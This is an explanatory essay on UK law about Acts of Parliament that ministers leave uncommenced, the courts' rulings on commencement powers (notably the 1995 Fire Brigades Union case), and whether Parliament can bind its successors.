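When Lord Skelmersdale, a former minister, heard Norton's figures in 2013, he first thought of changes of government as an explanation. Section 1 of the Equality Act 2010 fits this explanation well. It requires certain public bodies, when making strategic decisions, to consider how they might reduce inequalities resulting from social and economic disadvantage. Labour got it through Parliament in April 2010 and lost office in May. That November Theresa May, the minister for equalities in the new coalition, announced that the government would not bring it into force.

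The duty survived because Parliament later gave devolved ministers the power to bring it into force, through the Scotland Act 2016 and the Wales Act 2017. Scotland did so in April 2018 and Wales in March 2021. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to do the same in England, but the duty had still not started there in spring 2025, fifteen years after Royal Assent.

Ministers can also change their minds without losing an election. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 followed the Leveson inquiry into press misconduct and a deal between the three main parties. Under it, newspapers that stayed outside an officially recognised regulator would usually have had to pay both sides' legal costs when sued, even if they won. Most of the national press objected strongly. In 2015 the Culture Secretary said he was not yet inclined to bring the section into force, and in 2018 one of his successors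 announced that the government would repeal it. Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

The same Act had a second incentive for newspapers to join a regulator, in sections 34 to 39, which exposed those outside to extra damages. Parliament set these sections to start automatically, one year after a royal charter created a body to recognise press regulators, rather than leaving the date to a minister. The body was created in November 2014 and the sections started in November 2015, even though the government was already losing enthusiasm for section 40. The two measures offer something close to a controlled comparison. They shared an Act, a purpose and opponents, but section 40 needed a minister's signature to start and never came into force.

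**Practical difficulty** is harder to separate from policy choice. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required commercial pornography sites to check that their users were adults. Ministers appointed the British Board of Film Classification as regulator and, after earlier dates had slipped, set 15 July 2019 as the start date. A few weeks beforehand, they discovered that they had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules, as European law then required, and postponed the checks. In October 2019 they made a policy decision to abandon Part 3, saying that a wider law on online harms would achieve its aims. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced Part 3, and age checks became compulsory across pornography sites in July 2025, more than eight years after Parliament first legislated for them.

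An older, smaller example is Part III of the Charities Act 1992, which contained a new system for licensing public charitable collections. By July 1994 a government review was reporting concern that nobody had properly thought through the practical consequences of some of the new rules. Officials consulted, published the responses in January 1996 and planned a working group for that September, aiming to bring Part III into force in June 1998. When Nathan spoke in July 1997, the working group did not yet exist. Parliament put a replacement scheme into the Charities Act 2006, but ministers did not bring that into force either.

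The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 was delayed by a defect in its text. The Act helps people with a claim against a business that was insured but has become insolvent. Under the previous law, which dated from 1930, claimants could usually get the insurance money only after establishing the insolvent company's liability, and sometimes had to have a dissolved company restored to the register to sue it. The 2010 Act lets them claim directly against the insurer.

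The 2010 Act met no political resistance. *Legislation in limbo* quotes the official notes, which called the bill "largely uncontroversial", and records that both sides of the Commons welcomed it without debate. In 2013 the blog's writer could find no reason for the delay. The Act's list of insolvency procedures had gaps, so bringing it into force would have taken away rights that some claimants had under the 1930 law. The bill had passed so easily that nobody in either House noticed the gaps. Parliament corrected the list in the Insurance Act 2015, and the 2010 Act came into force on 1 August 2016, after claimants had spent six years under the rules it was supposed to replace.

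In some cases, not bringing a provision into force was plainly the right decision. The Football Spectators Act 1989 would have required everyone attending a match to carry a membership card. Parliament passed it in the autumn after the Hillsborough disaster, in which a crush at a football ground killed 97 people. Two months later, the judge leading the inquiry, Lord Justice Taylor, advised against the card scheme. McIntosh cited the case against Nathan's argument for time limits, since a fixed start date might have forced the scheme on clubs before Taylor reported. This is a good argument for flexibility in the first year or two, but Taylor's report gave no reason to keep the scheme available for years afterwards.

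Parliament also passes some provisions in the hope that nobody will need them. Schedule 1 to the Representation of the People Act 1985 could come into force only if a minister was satisfied that it was necessary to prevent serious abuse of postal voting in Northern Ireland. Provisions like this inflate the totals for uncommenced legislation, since they may never have been needed.

The least creditable reason, and the hardest to document, is that ministers never intended to bring a section into force. In the 2013 debate Baroness Royall of Blaisdon, who led the Labour peers, passed on a remark that someone had overheard from a member of the Commons about a section the Lords had added to a bill. The member had said that it didn't really matter because "they won't implement it anyway". The story is second-hand and nobody in it is named, but a government short of time could accept an unwelcome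 amendment to get its bill through and then never bring the amended section into force.

### How the wait ends

A provision is no longer awaiting commencement once ministers bring it into force, in whole or for one nation, or Parliament repeals it, with or without a replacement. The table shows how long each of the main cases took. It also includes another repealed provision, a section of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 that would have allowed judges to try complex fraud cases without a jury.

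| Provision | Royal Assent | Outcome | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 | March 2010 | In force August 2016, after correction | 6 years |
| Digital Economy Act 2017, age-check duty | April 2017 | Replaced by an Act of October 2023 | 6½ years |
| Equality Act 2010, section 1: Scotland | April 2010 | In force April 2018 | 8 years |
| Criminal Justice Act 2003, section 43 | November 2003 | Repealed by an Act of May 2012 | 8½ years |
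| Equality Act 2010, section 1: Wales | April 2010 | In force March 2021 | 11 years |
| Crime and Courts Act 2013, section 40 | April 2013 | Repealed by an Act of May 2024 | 11 years |
| Care Act 2014, section 15 | May 2014 | Not in force in July 2026 | 12 years so far |
| Equality Act 2010, section 1: England | April 2010 | Not in force in spring 2025 | 15 years by then |

The fraud provision was unusual because, as with the Easter Act, ministers could not bring it into force without a vote in both Houses, which they never obtained. Oxford University Press's *Timeline of recent legislation* lists its repeal among many measures in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which a different government introduced to undo several of its predecessor's policies.

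Many uncommenced provisions remain on the statute book because repeal, unlike commencement, normally requires another Act. Ministers announced in March 2018 that they would repeal section 40, but Parliament did not pass the repeal until six years later. Nathan noticed the same pattern in the 1997 paper, where departments repeatedly said that they might repeal a provision but had not had an opportunity. In some cases, a later Act had superseded or contradicted the uncommenced provision without repealing it. McIntosh promised that departments preparing large bills would look for chances to repeal such provisions.

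The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, occasionally prepares Statute Law (Repeals) Bills to repeal some of the remaining obsolete and uncommenced provisions in bulk. Gardiner cited the one that became law in 2013. These bills suit provisions that no longer matter to anyone. They are little use for provisions like the care cap, which several governments have declined to bring into force but a future one might want.

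An abandoned provision can still be brought into force until it is repealed. According to the 1997 paper's note on the Building Act 1984, then thirteen years old, the department had no plans to commence the sections not yet in force but was keeping the need for them under review. Nathan asked whether the public, or even Parliament, knew that those sections "may suddenly spring into life".

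## Can a minister lawfully leave an Act uncommenced for ever?

A minister can lawfully leave a provision uncommenced for decades, but cannot lawfully decide never to bring it into force. Only Parliament can make that decision, by repealing the provision. The department responsible for the Building Act acted lawfully in 1997 because it was still keeping the uncommenced sections under review.

The rule comes from *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1995), known as the Fire Brigades Union case after one of the unions that brought it. Five Law Lords heard the case and split three to two. The Law Lords were senior judges who sat in the House of Lords, and a committee of them served as the country's highest court until 2009.

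### The compensation scheme of 1988

From 1964 the government compensated victims of violent crime without an Act authorising it. Ministers used the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds without a statute, and in law each payment was a gift. A board of senior lawyers assessed claims one by one, awarding roughly what the victim could have won by suing the attacker, including lost earnings. The board paid £400,000 in its first year. By 1984 it was paying more than £35 million a year, and nearly fifty thousand claims were outstanding.

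A royal commission recommended in 1978 that the scheme should have a statutory basis, and Parliament provided one in sections 108 to 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. These sections kept the same method of assessment but gave victims a right to compensation and an appeal to the courts. Section 171(1) left the start date to the Home Secretary, in the usual wording. The board, already overworked, asked for a delay, and the old scheme continued.

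The government then changed its mind about the cost. Kenneth Clarke, the Home Secretary, announced a cheaper scheme in November 1992, and his successor, Michael Howard, set out the details in a White Paper (a statement of government policy) in December 1993. The trouble arose from paragraph 38, in which the government stated that the 1988 provisions "will not now be implemented" and that it would have them repealed when it had a suitable bill.

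Howard's tariff scheme paid a fixed sum for each type of injury, from £1,000 for broken teeth to £250,000 for permanent disability (Mills, 1994, *\`Arrogant' Howard broke law*). It made no separate payment for lost earnings, so people too badly injured to work for years stood to lose the most. The government expected it to cost about £225 million a year by 2000–01, against £550 million if nothing changed. Howard introduced it on 1 April 1994, again under the prerogative.

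The Lords tried to stop Howard by amending a criminal justice bill so that the 1988 scheme would start six months after the bill became law. On 20 October 1994 he asked the Commons to reject the change (Hansard (1994)), and the amendment failed. Leigh (1995), in *The Prerogative, Legislative Power, and the Democratic Deficit*, points out that the government could have used the same bill to repeal the 1988 scheme but for some reason did not. Repeal would have left the unions with no case.

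### How the judges divided

Eleven unions and similar bodies, whose members risked assault at work, had already gone to court. They asked the judges to declare that Howard had acted unlawfully by refusing to start the 1988 scheme and by introducing the tariff, and to order him to start the scheme. Two High Court judges rejected all their requests in May 1994. In November the Court of Appeal ruled against the tariff scheme by two to one, and in April 1995 the Law Lords upheld that ruling.

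| Judge | Did Howard have to start the 1988 scheme? | Could he introduce the tariff scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| **Court of Appeal** | | |
| Sir Thomas Bingham | Yes, once he properly judged it appropriate, but rising costs justified delay | No |
| Lord Justice Morritt | No | No |
| Lord Justice Hobhouse | No | Yes |
| **House of Lords** | | |
| Lord Browne-Wilkinson | No | No |
| Lord Lloyd | Found no need to decide whether he had a duty | No |
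| Lord Nicholls | No | No |
| Lord Keith | No | Yes |
| Lord Mustill | No | Yes |

If the High Court judges are included, ten judges considered the tariff scheme and divided five to five.

### What the majority decided

All five Law Lords dismissed the unions' claim that Howard had broken a duty to bring the 1988 scheme into force. Browne-Wilkinson observed that the same commencement clause covered new rules on extradition, and that it would be absurd to oblige a minister to bring those rules into force if a later treaty made them unsuitable. He added that when Parliament wants to hold a minister to a date, it puts a time limit in the Act.

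It followed that no court could order Howard to start the scheme. A minister who disobeyed such an order would be in contempt of court. Nicholls thought such an order would also take judges into "the very heart of the legislative process", and that much clearer words would be needed in the Act before a court could infer that Parliament wanted this.

The minister nevertheless has a duty to consider whether to bring the provisions into force. Sections 108 to 117 were not in force, but section 171, which contained the commencement power, had been in force since Royal Assent. Nicholls reasoned that Parliament grants such a power to help bring legislation into effect, so whoever holds it must consider in good faith whether to use it. The duty continues after a decision not to use the power, and it binds each new holder of the office until a minister commences the provisions or Parliament repeals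 them. The Lord Advocate, who argued the government's case, accepted that Howard had to keep commencement under review.

Howard therefore had no power to give up his discretion, for himself or for later Home Secretaries. In Browne-Wilkinson's view, his attempt to do so in the White Paper was unlawful even though it bound nobody. Lloyd distinguished delaying a provision from giving up the power to bring it into force. He called the Lord Advocate's argument that Howard or a successor could always change his mind "little short of fanciful". He thought the court should believe ministers who said they would not implement a scheme.

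The tariff scheme made Howard's position worse. Browne-Wilkinson held that a minister cannot cause an event and then rely on it as the reason for not bringing an Act into force. Howard was winding up the old board, with its experienced assessors, and setting up a new authority to apply the tariff, which would make the 1988 scheme impossible to start, or at least more expensive. Nicholls objected to the same steps because they would leave Howard with no realistic prospect of keeping open the question of whether to start the 1988 scheme. Howard first had to ask Parliament to repeal the 1988 provisions if he wanted to take those steps.

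The broad rule against ministers creating obstacles to commencement is Browne-Wilkinson's. Nicholls's version is narrower and covers only changes that would in practice remove the choice to bring the Act into force. A minister who made an Act somewhat more expensive to start might break Browne-Wilkinson's rule but not Nicholls's.

The majority also had to explain how an Act that was not in force could limit the prerogative. A 1920 ruling about a hotel the Crown had requisitioned in wartime held that a statute displaces the prerogative on the same subject. The Law Lords agreed that this rule did not help the unions, because the compensation sections were not in force. The majority held that the prerogative power survived, but that Howard had abused it by using it in a way that conflicted with his continuing responsibility under section 171.

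Leigh thinks they reached the right result for the wrong reasons. He prefers the Court of Appeal's approach, under which an unrepealed Act limits the prerogative even before it starts. A government that changed its mind would then have to ask Parliament for new legislation, which Leigh considers no great burden. This test would be simpler, since a court would not have to decide whether a minister had really ruled out commencing the Act. But under it, the changes that ministers made to the old scheme in 1990 and 1992 might also have been unlawful, which nobody in the case argued.

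The unions would probably not have won on the White Paper alone, had Howard not introduced a rival scheme. Nicholls agreed that Howard had misunderstood his duty, but saw no need for a remedy for that alone, because Howard would reconsider and refuse again on grounds of cost. Without Nicholls, there was no majority for a remedy. This limits the ruling's practical reach, since most uncommenced provisions have no rival scheme. For example, when Theresa May announced in 2010 that the government would not bring section 1 of the Equality Act into force, there was no existing system to dismantle. A claimant might have persuaded a court that the announcement went too far and still have obtained very little.

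### When a minister may refuse to start an Act

In the House of Lords judgment, Browne-Wilkinson expressly rejected both the proposition that a minister may never refuse to bring an Act into force and the government's claim that the minister's discretion had no limits. He thought Parliament meant the minister to start the provisions when it was appropriate, "unless there is a subsequent change of circumstances which would render it inappropriate". The minister may therefore decline if later events make the provisions undesirable, as long as the minister did not engineer those events.

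Nicholls gave examples of what might count. Officials drafting the regulations might find a serious flaw in the Act, there might be an economic crisis, or the government might decide that it was no longer "politic" to raise the money. The last example could cover many ordinary political decisions. Nicholls accepted that Howard was entitled to consider the cost of the 1988 scheme when he decided against starting it. Howard lost because he treated that decision as final and then acted on it.

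Lloyd came closest among the majority to saying that ministers must eventually bring every Act into force. He read section 171 as a power to decide "when, but not whether". But he left open whether the Home Secretary had a duty to start the scheme once he judged it appropriate, and he found no misuse of power in the four years of delay before Clarke's announcement. He also remarked that many provisions on the statute book had never come into force, and gave the Easter Act as an example.

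The government's current position is that it keeps the Easter Act under review, which fits the ruling well. Chuter Ede's answer in 1951, that no Order could be made until the churches agreed, would be riskier today, because a minister who wrongly believes that the law forbids an Order is not considering whether to make one. However, the Easter Act has an unusual commencement clause, so a court might need to adjust the 1995 reasoning before applying it.

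### The case for keeping judges out

Keith thought the courts should not decide the question. In his view, a commencement clause creates no duty to the public, and choosing a start date is a political and administrative decision for which the minister answers to Parliament. He accepted that Howard had to keep the 1988 scheme under review, but said he owed this duty only to Parliament. On this reasoning, Howard breached no duty to the public by announcing that he would not start the scheme. Victims had hoped for the scheme, but the announcement did not take away any right they already held.

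The judges disagreed about who could complain. Browne-Wilkinson accepted that victims had no right to money under the old scheme, but said they had a legitimate expectation of it, which was enough for them to seek judicial review. Keith replied that this doctrine protects particular people whom a decision directly affects, and cannot extend to the public at large.

Mustill, with whom Keith agreed, made the fuller argument. A court normally judges a decision on the facts as they stood when the minister made it, but a failure to bring an Act into force does not happen at a particular moment. If the courts could review it, every uncommenced provision would be open to challenge at any time, as budgets and policies changed. Parliament had its own ways of putting pressure on a slow minister, and Mustill did not believe that it had meant judges to do this instead.

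He was also unpersuaded that Howard had surrendered his power. A minister's statement cannot legally prevent that minister, or a successor, from later doing the opposite. The tariff scheme was not "in tablets of stone" either. Abolishing it would be slow and expensive, but Howard had just abolished a thirty-year-old scheme, and a future Home Secretary with different priorities could do the same to his.

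Mustill's most awkward point for the majority was that the old scheme was as expensive as the 1988 one, because it used the same method of assessment. If Howard could lawfully refuse to start the 1988 scheme because the country could not afford it, Mustill asked, why should he have to go on paying the same amounts under the old one? The majority's answer seemed to oblige him to do under the prerogative what he did not have to do under the Act. Nicholls, who voted with the majority, called this the real difficulty in the case.

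A ruling for the unions would not achieve much either, Mustill thought. The court could declare that Howard must keep the power under review in good faith. Howard could reply that he had reviewed it carefully and still thought the scheme too expensive, and that would be the end of the matter. Besides, Parliament had voted money for the tariff scheme in 1994, and it seemed strange to call it an abuse to spend the money on what it was for. (The Lord Advocate did not press the point, and conceded that the vote could not make an unlawful scheme lawful.)

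Mustill said that the growth of judicial review over the previous thirty years had greatly benefited the public, because Parliament's own checks on ministers had sometimes seemed to fall short. But he objected that this case pushed the courts up to a boundary between judges and Parliament that had stood since the Bill of Rights of 1688.

Lloyd answered that he saw no difference between a power to bring an Act into force and any other power that Parliament gives a minister. Parliament judges whether the minister has used the power wisely, and the courts judge whether the use was lawful. He did not understand the idea of a duty owed to Parliament but not to the public.

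The two sides were closer on the law than their language suggests. Mustill accepted that a minister must not simply ignore a commencement power, and that it might be an abuse to make irreversible changes that left an Act unable to operate. Nicholls accepted that the tariff scheme was not irrevocable. They disagreed mainly about a question of fact, whether anyone would realistically go back to the 1988 scheme once the old board had gone. Nicholls was surely right that nobody would. The dissenters can fairly point out that the elected House had refused to force the scheme into operation six months earlier, but that vote did not repeal the Act.

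### Parliament's answer in 1995

Hansard's *Criminal Injuries Compensation* (1995) records Howard telling MPs on the day of the judgment that the ruling was about how he had introduced the tariff scheme, not its merits. The government remained firmly committed to a tariff. It withdrew the 1994 version and temporarily restored the old scheme, according to The Lawyer's *Victims of an unequal system*.

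On 11 May, five weeks after the judgment, ministers did what Nicholls had said they should have done first and introduced a bill to repeal the 1988 provisions and give the Home Secretary power to set up a new scheme (Hansard (1995)). At second reading Howard described an "enhanced tariff scheme", with simple fixed payments for most victims and more generous compensation for the worst injured (Hansard's *Criminal Injuries Compensation Bill*).

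The *Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995* (1995) received Royal Assent on 8 November, and its section 12 repealed the scheme in sections 108 to 117 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* (1988). Those sections had been on the statute book for just over seven years and had never been in force. The official online text of the 1988 Act still has the heading "prospective" above the row of dots that replaced them.

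The new Act required the Home Secretary to make a compensation scheme. The *Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995* (vLex, 1995) provides for a standard amount for each kind of injury and, in some cases, an additional amount for lost earnings, which the 1994 tariff had left out. Both Houses had to approve the scheme in draft. The Commons approved it on 6 December, and the Lords considered it five days later (Hansard, 1995).

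The unions won their case but never got the scheme they had sued over. Mustill had been right that a court could not make the government want the scheme. Still, their victory forced Howard to put his tariff before Parliament, and the resulting version was better for people who could not work.

### The armed forces and the employment tribunal

The 1995 ruling did not settle what a court should do when a minister keeps an Act under review but continues to postpone its commencement. Mr Justice Bourne had to answer that question in the High Court in *The British Medical Association v Secretary of State for Defence* (2022).

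Members of the armed forces, unlike most employees, cannot bring a claim for unfair dismissal to an employment tribunal, though they can bring some other claims, such as for discrimination. Parliament legislated to change this in 1993, but ministers never brought the section into force. Parliament tried again in section 192 of the Employment Rights Act 1996. The main version of that section would let the government extend tribunal rights to service personnel by Order in Council, with exceptions and conditions, such as a requirement to use the forces' internal complaints system first. A temporary version keeps the exclusion in place until the Secretary of State appoints a day for the main version to take effect.

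No Secretary of State had appointed a day for section 192 to start by July 2019, when Dr Glynn Evans left the Army Reserve and wanted to claim unfair dismissal. He and the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, went to court in January 2020 over the failure to consider starting the section. The Ministry of Defence replied that a review already under way would deal with the question. The judge at that stage refused to let the claim proceed, since the ministry was about to do what the claimants wanted, but ordered the ministry to pay their costs because it had not offered to do so before they sued.

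In January 2021 the ministry told the claimants that it would not bring section 192 into force "at this time", because its immediate priority was to improve the internal complaints system. It would not seek repeal either, since a later government might want the section. It said the decision was not permanent and there would be a fuller review once the complaints reforms had settled in. In his White Paper, Howard had taken almost the opposite position on each point. The BMA sued again, and Evans later withdrew.

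Bourne remarked that it takes some effort to find out what the 1995 case decided, because the five speeches hardly refer to one another. He drew two binding rules from them. The first is that a court cannot order a minister to appoint a day under an open-ended commencement power. The second is that the minister must consider from time to time whether to appoint one, until the provisions come into force or Parliament repeals them.

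Bourne then had to decide how closely a court may examine the minister's reasons. He thought that no majority of the judges in 1995 would have reviewed whether a decision to wait and reconsider later was reasonable, but that they would have considered a claim of bad faith. The ministry did not argue that its decision was beyond review. Bourne settled on "light touch" review. The minister, acting in good faith, decides which factors matter and how much, and a court intervenes only if the decision is so unreasonable that no rational minister could have made it.

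Under that approach, the BMA lost on every ground. It complained that no minister had considered the question properly for 24 years, and that officials had then considered it only partially and put off the difficult issues to a later review. Bourne held that the law did not require full consideration. A duty to consider something from time to time includes the power to decide when to consider it next.

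The BMA also criticised officials' advice to the minister, with some success. Bourne found that it wrongly listed claims over wage deductions among those that section 192 would allow. He also called some of its reasoning unconvincing, including a confident but unexplained statement that the change would need another Act. He thought none of this mattered because the decision was simple. The complaints system and the tribunal would have to work alongside each other, so he thought it made sense to reform the complaints system before opening the tribunal. He also held that the minister did not need to compare their costs before deciding to wait.

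The most important part of the judgment is probably Bourne's refusal to make the minister identify a change of circumstances since 1996. Counsel for the BMA had relied on Browne-Wilkinson's statement that a minister should bring an Act into force when appropriate unless something has happened to make that inappropriate. Bourne said that the minister's duty was simply to consider whether to bring section 192 into force, and that there could be any number of reasons not to. If that is right, a minister who has always disliked a provision can lawfully keep it out of force by giving a rational reason every few years.

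Lewis (2022), in *The justiciability of legislative commencement decisions*, reads the case as confirming that the courts can review these decisions, but warns that claimants face "an uphill struggle". Some claimants may have slightly better prospects. Section 192 lets ministers choose which rights to extend and on what terms, as well as when, and Bourne gave this as one reason for scrutinising the decision lightly. Courts might look slightly more closely at a decision under a provision that left only the date to the minister. A higher court could also return to Browne-Wilkinson's stricter wording, since Bourne was sitting in the High Court.

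### When Parliament has fixed the date

Claimants do much better if the Act contains a date. The Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003, an Act of the Scottish Parliament, let ministers choose when most of it would start, but one chapter, on patients held in conditions of excessive security, had to start by 1 May 2006. The UK Supreme Court quotes both commencement clauses in *RM v Scottish Ministers* (2012).

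Section 268, in that chapter, was supposed to let patients in ordinary psychiatric hospitals ask a tribunal to declare that their conditions were too restrictive. It applied only to "qualifying" patients in "qualifying" hospitals, and left ministers to define both terms in regulations. More than six years after the date passed, ministers had still not made the regulations, so no patient could use the section even though it was in force.

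One of those patients, a man in Leverndale Hospital since 1995, took the Scottish ministers to court and lost twice, but the Supreme Court found unanimously in his favour in November 2012. According to its press summary, *RM (AP) v The Scottish Ministers (Scotland)* (2012), ministers had argued that they had no duty to make regulations because section 268 gave nobody a right. The court called this circular, since the only reason nobody had a right was that ministers had not made the regulations. By setting a date, the Scottish Parliament had shown that it wanted the section to work by then, and ministers could not use their discretion to defeat that purpose.

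The majority's reasoning in 1995 also rested on the principle that a minister must not use a power to frustrate the Act that grants it. The difference is that a fixed date gives the court something definite to measure delay against. The case also shows that a provision can come into force and still have no effect if it depends on regulations that nobody has made.

### The campus free speech Act

The most recent challenge concerned a commencement date that was set and then withdrawn. The Conservatives had passed the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act to strengthen free speech duties at English universities, and it was due to come into force in August 2024. Days beforehand, Bridget Phillipson, Education Secretary in the new Labour government, revoked the commencement regulations. She did so "in order to consider options, including its repeal", as Saha (2024) reported in *The likely repeal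 of England's free speech act is a tragedy*.

The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, applied for judicial review. Its argument about the commencement power closely resembled the unions' case against Howard. It said Phillipson had found a way to shelve the Act indefinitely without asking Parliament to repeal it (Free Speech Union). It also relied on the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, including certain beliefs.

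The equality argument had some success. Attenborough (2024), writing for the union in *Education Secretary faces court over shelving free speech laws*, quotes the judge who allowed the case to proceed as saying it was arguable that, even if Phillipson meant only to pause the Act, she could not just assume that the pause would have no significant impact. This gives claimants another way to challenge a commencement decision. If they can show that the minister skipped a step that another Act requires, they need not show that the minister has abandoned a power or acted irrationally.

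No court ruled on either argument. According to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that represented the union, the government announced a week before the hearing in January 2025 that it would bring most of the Act into force after all. The main new duties on universities came into force on 1 August 2025 (Department for Education, *Free speech rules to protect academic freedom come into force*, 2025), a year later than planned.

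The High Court later ordered Phillipson to pay the union's costs. The union's solicitors, writing in Local Government Lawyer, report the judge's finding that the claim had caused, or at least sped up, the government's change of position. He also noted evidence that the revocation was not simply meant to be temporary. A costs order sets no precedent on how far a minister may go in cancelling a start date. But the union had got most of the Act into force, whereas the unions in 1995 never got theirs into force.

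## Can an Act passed today bind later Parliaments and governments?

An Act cannot stop a later Parliament from repealing it, but while it is in force it binds every government. The word "bind" causes confusion because people use it for different aims. A politician may want an Act to limit what later Parliaments can enact, which British law almost certainly does not allow. Another may only want to stop ministers from doing something without going back to Parliament, which ordinary Acts do all the time. A third may want to make a change of policy more embarrassing or expensive, which an Act can do even if no court would enforce it.

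### Why the later Act wins

In the Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey's classic account of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever", and no person or body may set its legislation aside. Lord Hope (2011), in *Sovereignty in Question*, a lecture he gave while a Supreme Court judge, explained that Parliament therefore cannot bind its successors, because a later Parliament would no longer be sovereign if an earlier one could put a law beyond repeal.

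Parliament can also repeal an Act without intending to. If two Acts conflict, the later one normally prevails where they conflict, even if it never mentions the earlier one. Lawyers call this implied repeal, and two slum-clearance cases in the 1930s tested whether Parliament could prevent it.

An Act of 1919 set rules for compensating owners whose land was taken by public authorities. It also provided that inconsistent terms in other Acts "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then set less generous terms for slum property. In *Vauxhall Estates v Liverpool Corporation* (1932) and *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), the owners argued unsuccessfully that this wording protected the 1919 terms against later Acts. In the second case Lord Justice Maugham said that Parliament could not bind itself as to the form of later legislation, or legislate to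 stop a later Act on the same subject from repealing an earlier one by implication.

### Acts that need clear words to repeal

In 2002 the High Court made an exception to implied repeal. Magistrates had convicted Steven Thoburn, a Sunderland greengrocer, for using scales that weighed only in pounds and ounces. The metric rules rested on the European Communities Act 1972, and his lawyers argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which allowed both systems, had by implication repealed part of the 1972 Act.

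In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), Lord Justice Laws, sitting in the Queen's Bench Division, held that the two Acts did not conflict. He added that the 1972 Act was in any case a "constitutional statute", which Parliament could repeal only in express words or words that left no real doubt about its intention. A statute qualifies if it governs the relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or changes the scope of fundamental rights. McGarry's *Constitutional statutes* lists his other examples, which include Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights 1688 and the Human Rights Act 1998.

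This protects an important Act from accidental repeal, but not from deliberate repeal. Laws said that Parliament could not bind its successors "by stipulating against repeal" of the 1972 Act, a passage that an MP read to the Commons in January 2011 (Parallel Parliament (2011)). The protection comes from the judges, and nothing in his reasoning suggests that Parliament could secure it for an ordinary Act by labelling the Act constitutional.

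How firmly the exception is established is still disputed. *Constitutional Statutes* argues that judges, legislators and ministers have all accepted it. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Lord Neuberger and Lady Hale of the Supreme Court agreed that a court would want very clear words before accepting that an Act had amended something like the Bill of Rights. But Ekins argues in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that a later Act on the place of European law in Britain could have impliedly repealed even the 1972 Act. Opponents of the Northern Ireland Protocol relied on *Thoburn* to defend the Acts of Union, but the Supreme Court was "unimpressed" (Green 2023). It held that Parliament's clearly expressed will in the later legislation prevailed, so it did not need to decide whether some Acts rank above others.

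### Can Parliament make its own Acts harder to repeal?

A Parliament could more ambitiously try to restrain its successors by changing the procedure for repealing an Act, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority or a referendum. Several judges discussed this in the House of Lords case *Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005), although they did not have to decide it.

In the case, supporters of fox-hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004. The Parliament Act 1911 lets the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to shorten the delay from two years to one, and it later used the shortened procedure to pass the Hunting Act. The challengers argued that the 1949 Act was invalid because the Commons could not use its power under the 1911 Act to enlarge that same power. All nine Law Lords rejected this argument.

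Lord Steyn said that if Parliament could redistribute its power in this way, it could also require a two-thirds majority in both Houses for a particular purpose, and that the courts could not disregard such a change. Lady Hale similarly suggested that if Parliament could make it easier to legislate, it might also be able to make it harder.

Supporters of the manner and form theory accept that Parliament cannot put any subject beyond a later Parliament's reach, but say that it can change the steps needed to make an Act. Supporters argue that courts have to know what counts as an Act before they can obey one, and see no reason why Parliament should not define this by legislation.

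They can also point to cases from the former Empire. In 1929 New South Wales passed an Act that required a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. A new majority passed bills to remove both without a referendum. The Australian courts stopped the bills from being presented for royal assent, and the Privy Council upheld their decision in 1932.

Ekins thinks the colonial cases do not show whether Westminster can bind later Parliaments. Colonial legislatures got their powers from statutes that authorised them to regulate how they made law, while no statute gave Westminster its authority. He also thinks the 1911 Act gave Crown, Lords and Commons an additional way to act when they disagreed about a bill and left the ordinary way open, so it did not redefine Parliament. He argues that if a later Parliament made it clear that it was legislating despite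 an earlier procedural rule, the result would still be an Act.

Lord Bingham reasoned similarly in *Jackson*. He said that nothing in the 1911 Act prevented its own amendment, and that a clause forbidding amendment would not have bound later Parliaments anyway. He noted that in April 1911 the Commons had voted down a proposal to exclude bills modifying the Act from the new procedure.

The 1911 procedure cannot be used for a bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. According to Ekins, Bingham was alone among the judges in thinking that the Commons could use the procedure to delete that exception and then use it again to postpone an election. If the other judges were right, the exception is as close to an entrenched rule as British law has. But it protects only the Lords' veto, so the two Houses together can still change the maximum term by an ordinary Act.

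The opponents of the theory have the stronger argument as the law stands. Maugham's words in 1934 covered the form of later Acts as well as their content, while Steyn's and Hale's remarks were not needed to decide the case. But the 1934 case concerned a compensation clause, not special majorities. No British court has yet had to decide whether to enforce an Act that Parliament passed in breach of a referendum or two-thirds requirement that also applied to its own repeal. The Institute for Government's *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023) concludes that real entrenchment would require Britain to give up parliamentary sovereignty and adopt a constitution by some process other than ordinary legislation.

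### The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011

Parliament passed two Acts in 2011 that were meant to restrain whoever came next, and neither had a rule protecting it from repeal.

Before the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, a Prime Minister could in practice choose the date of a general election. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had formed a coalition in 2010, wanted assurance that neither would bring the government down to force an early election. The Act set elections five years apart. The Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* describes the only two exceptions: a Commons motion supported by two thirds of all MPs, or a vote of no confidence followed by 14 days in which no government won the House's confidence. The Senedd's *Triggering an early election* (2017) explains that the two thirds was of all 650 seats, including vacant ones, so the motion always needed 434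 votes.

In April 2017 Theresa May easily won the support of two-thirds of all MPs, which the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required for an early election, by 522 votes to 13. Boris Johnson, who had no majority, fell short on 4 September 2019, when MPs voted 298 to 56 for his motion (UK Parliament's *MPs vote against motion for an early general election*). Most Labour MPs abstained, because under the Act this was as effective as voting against. Two more attempts failed, on 9 September and 28 October (House of Commons Library).

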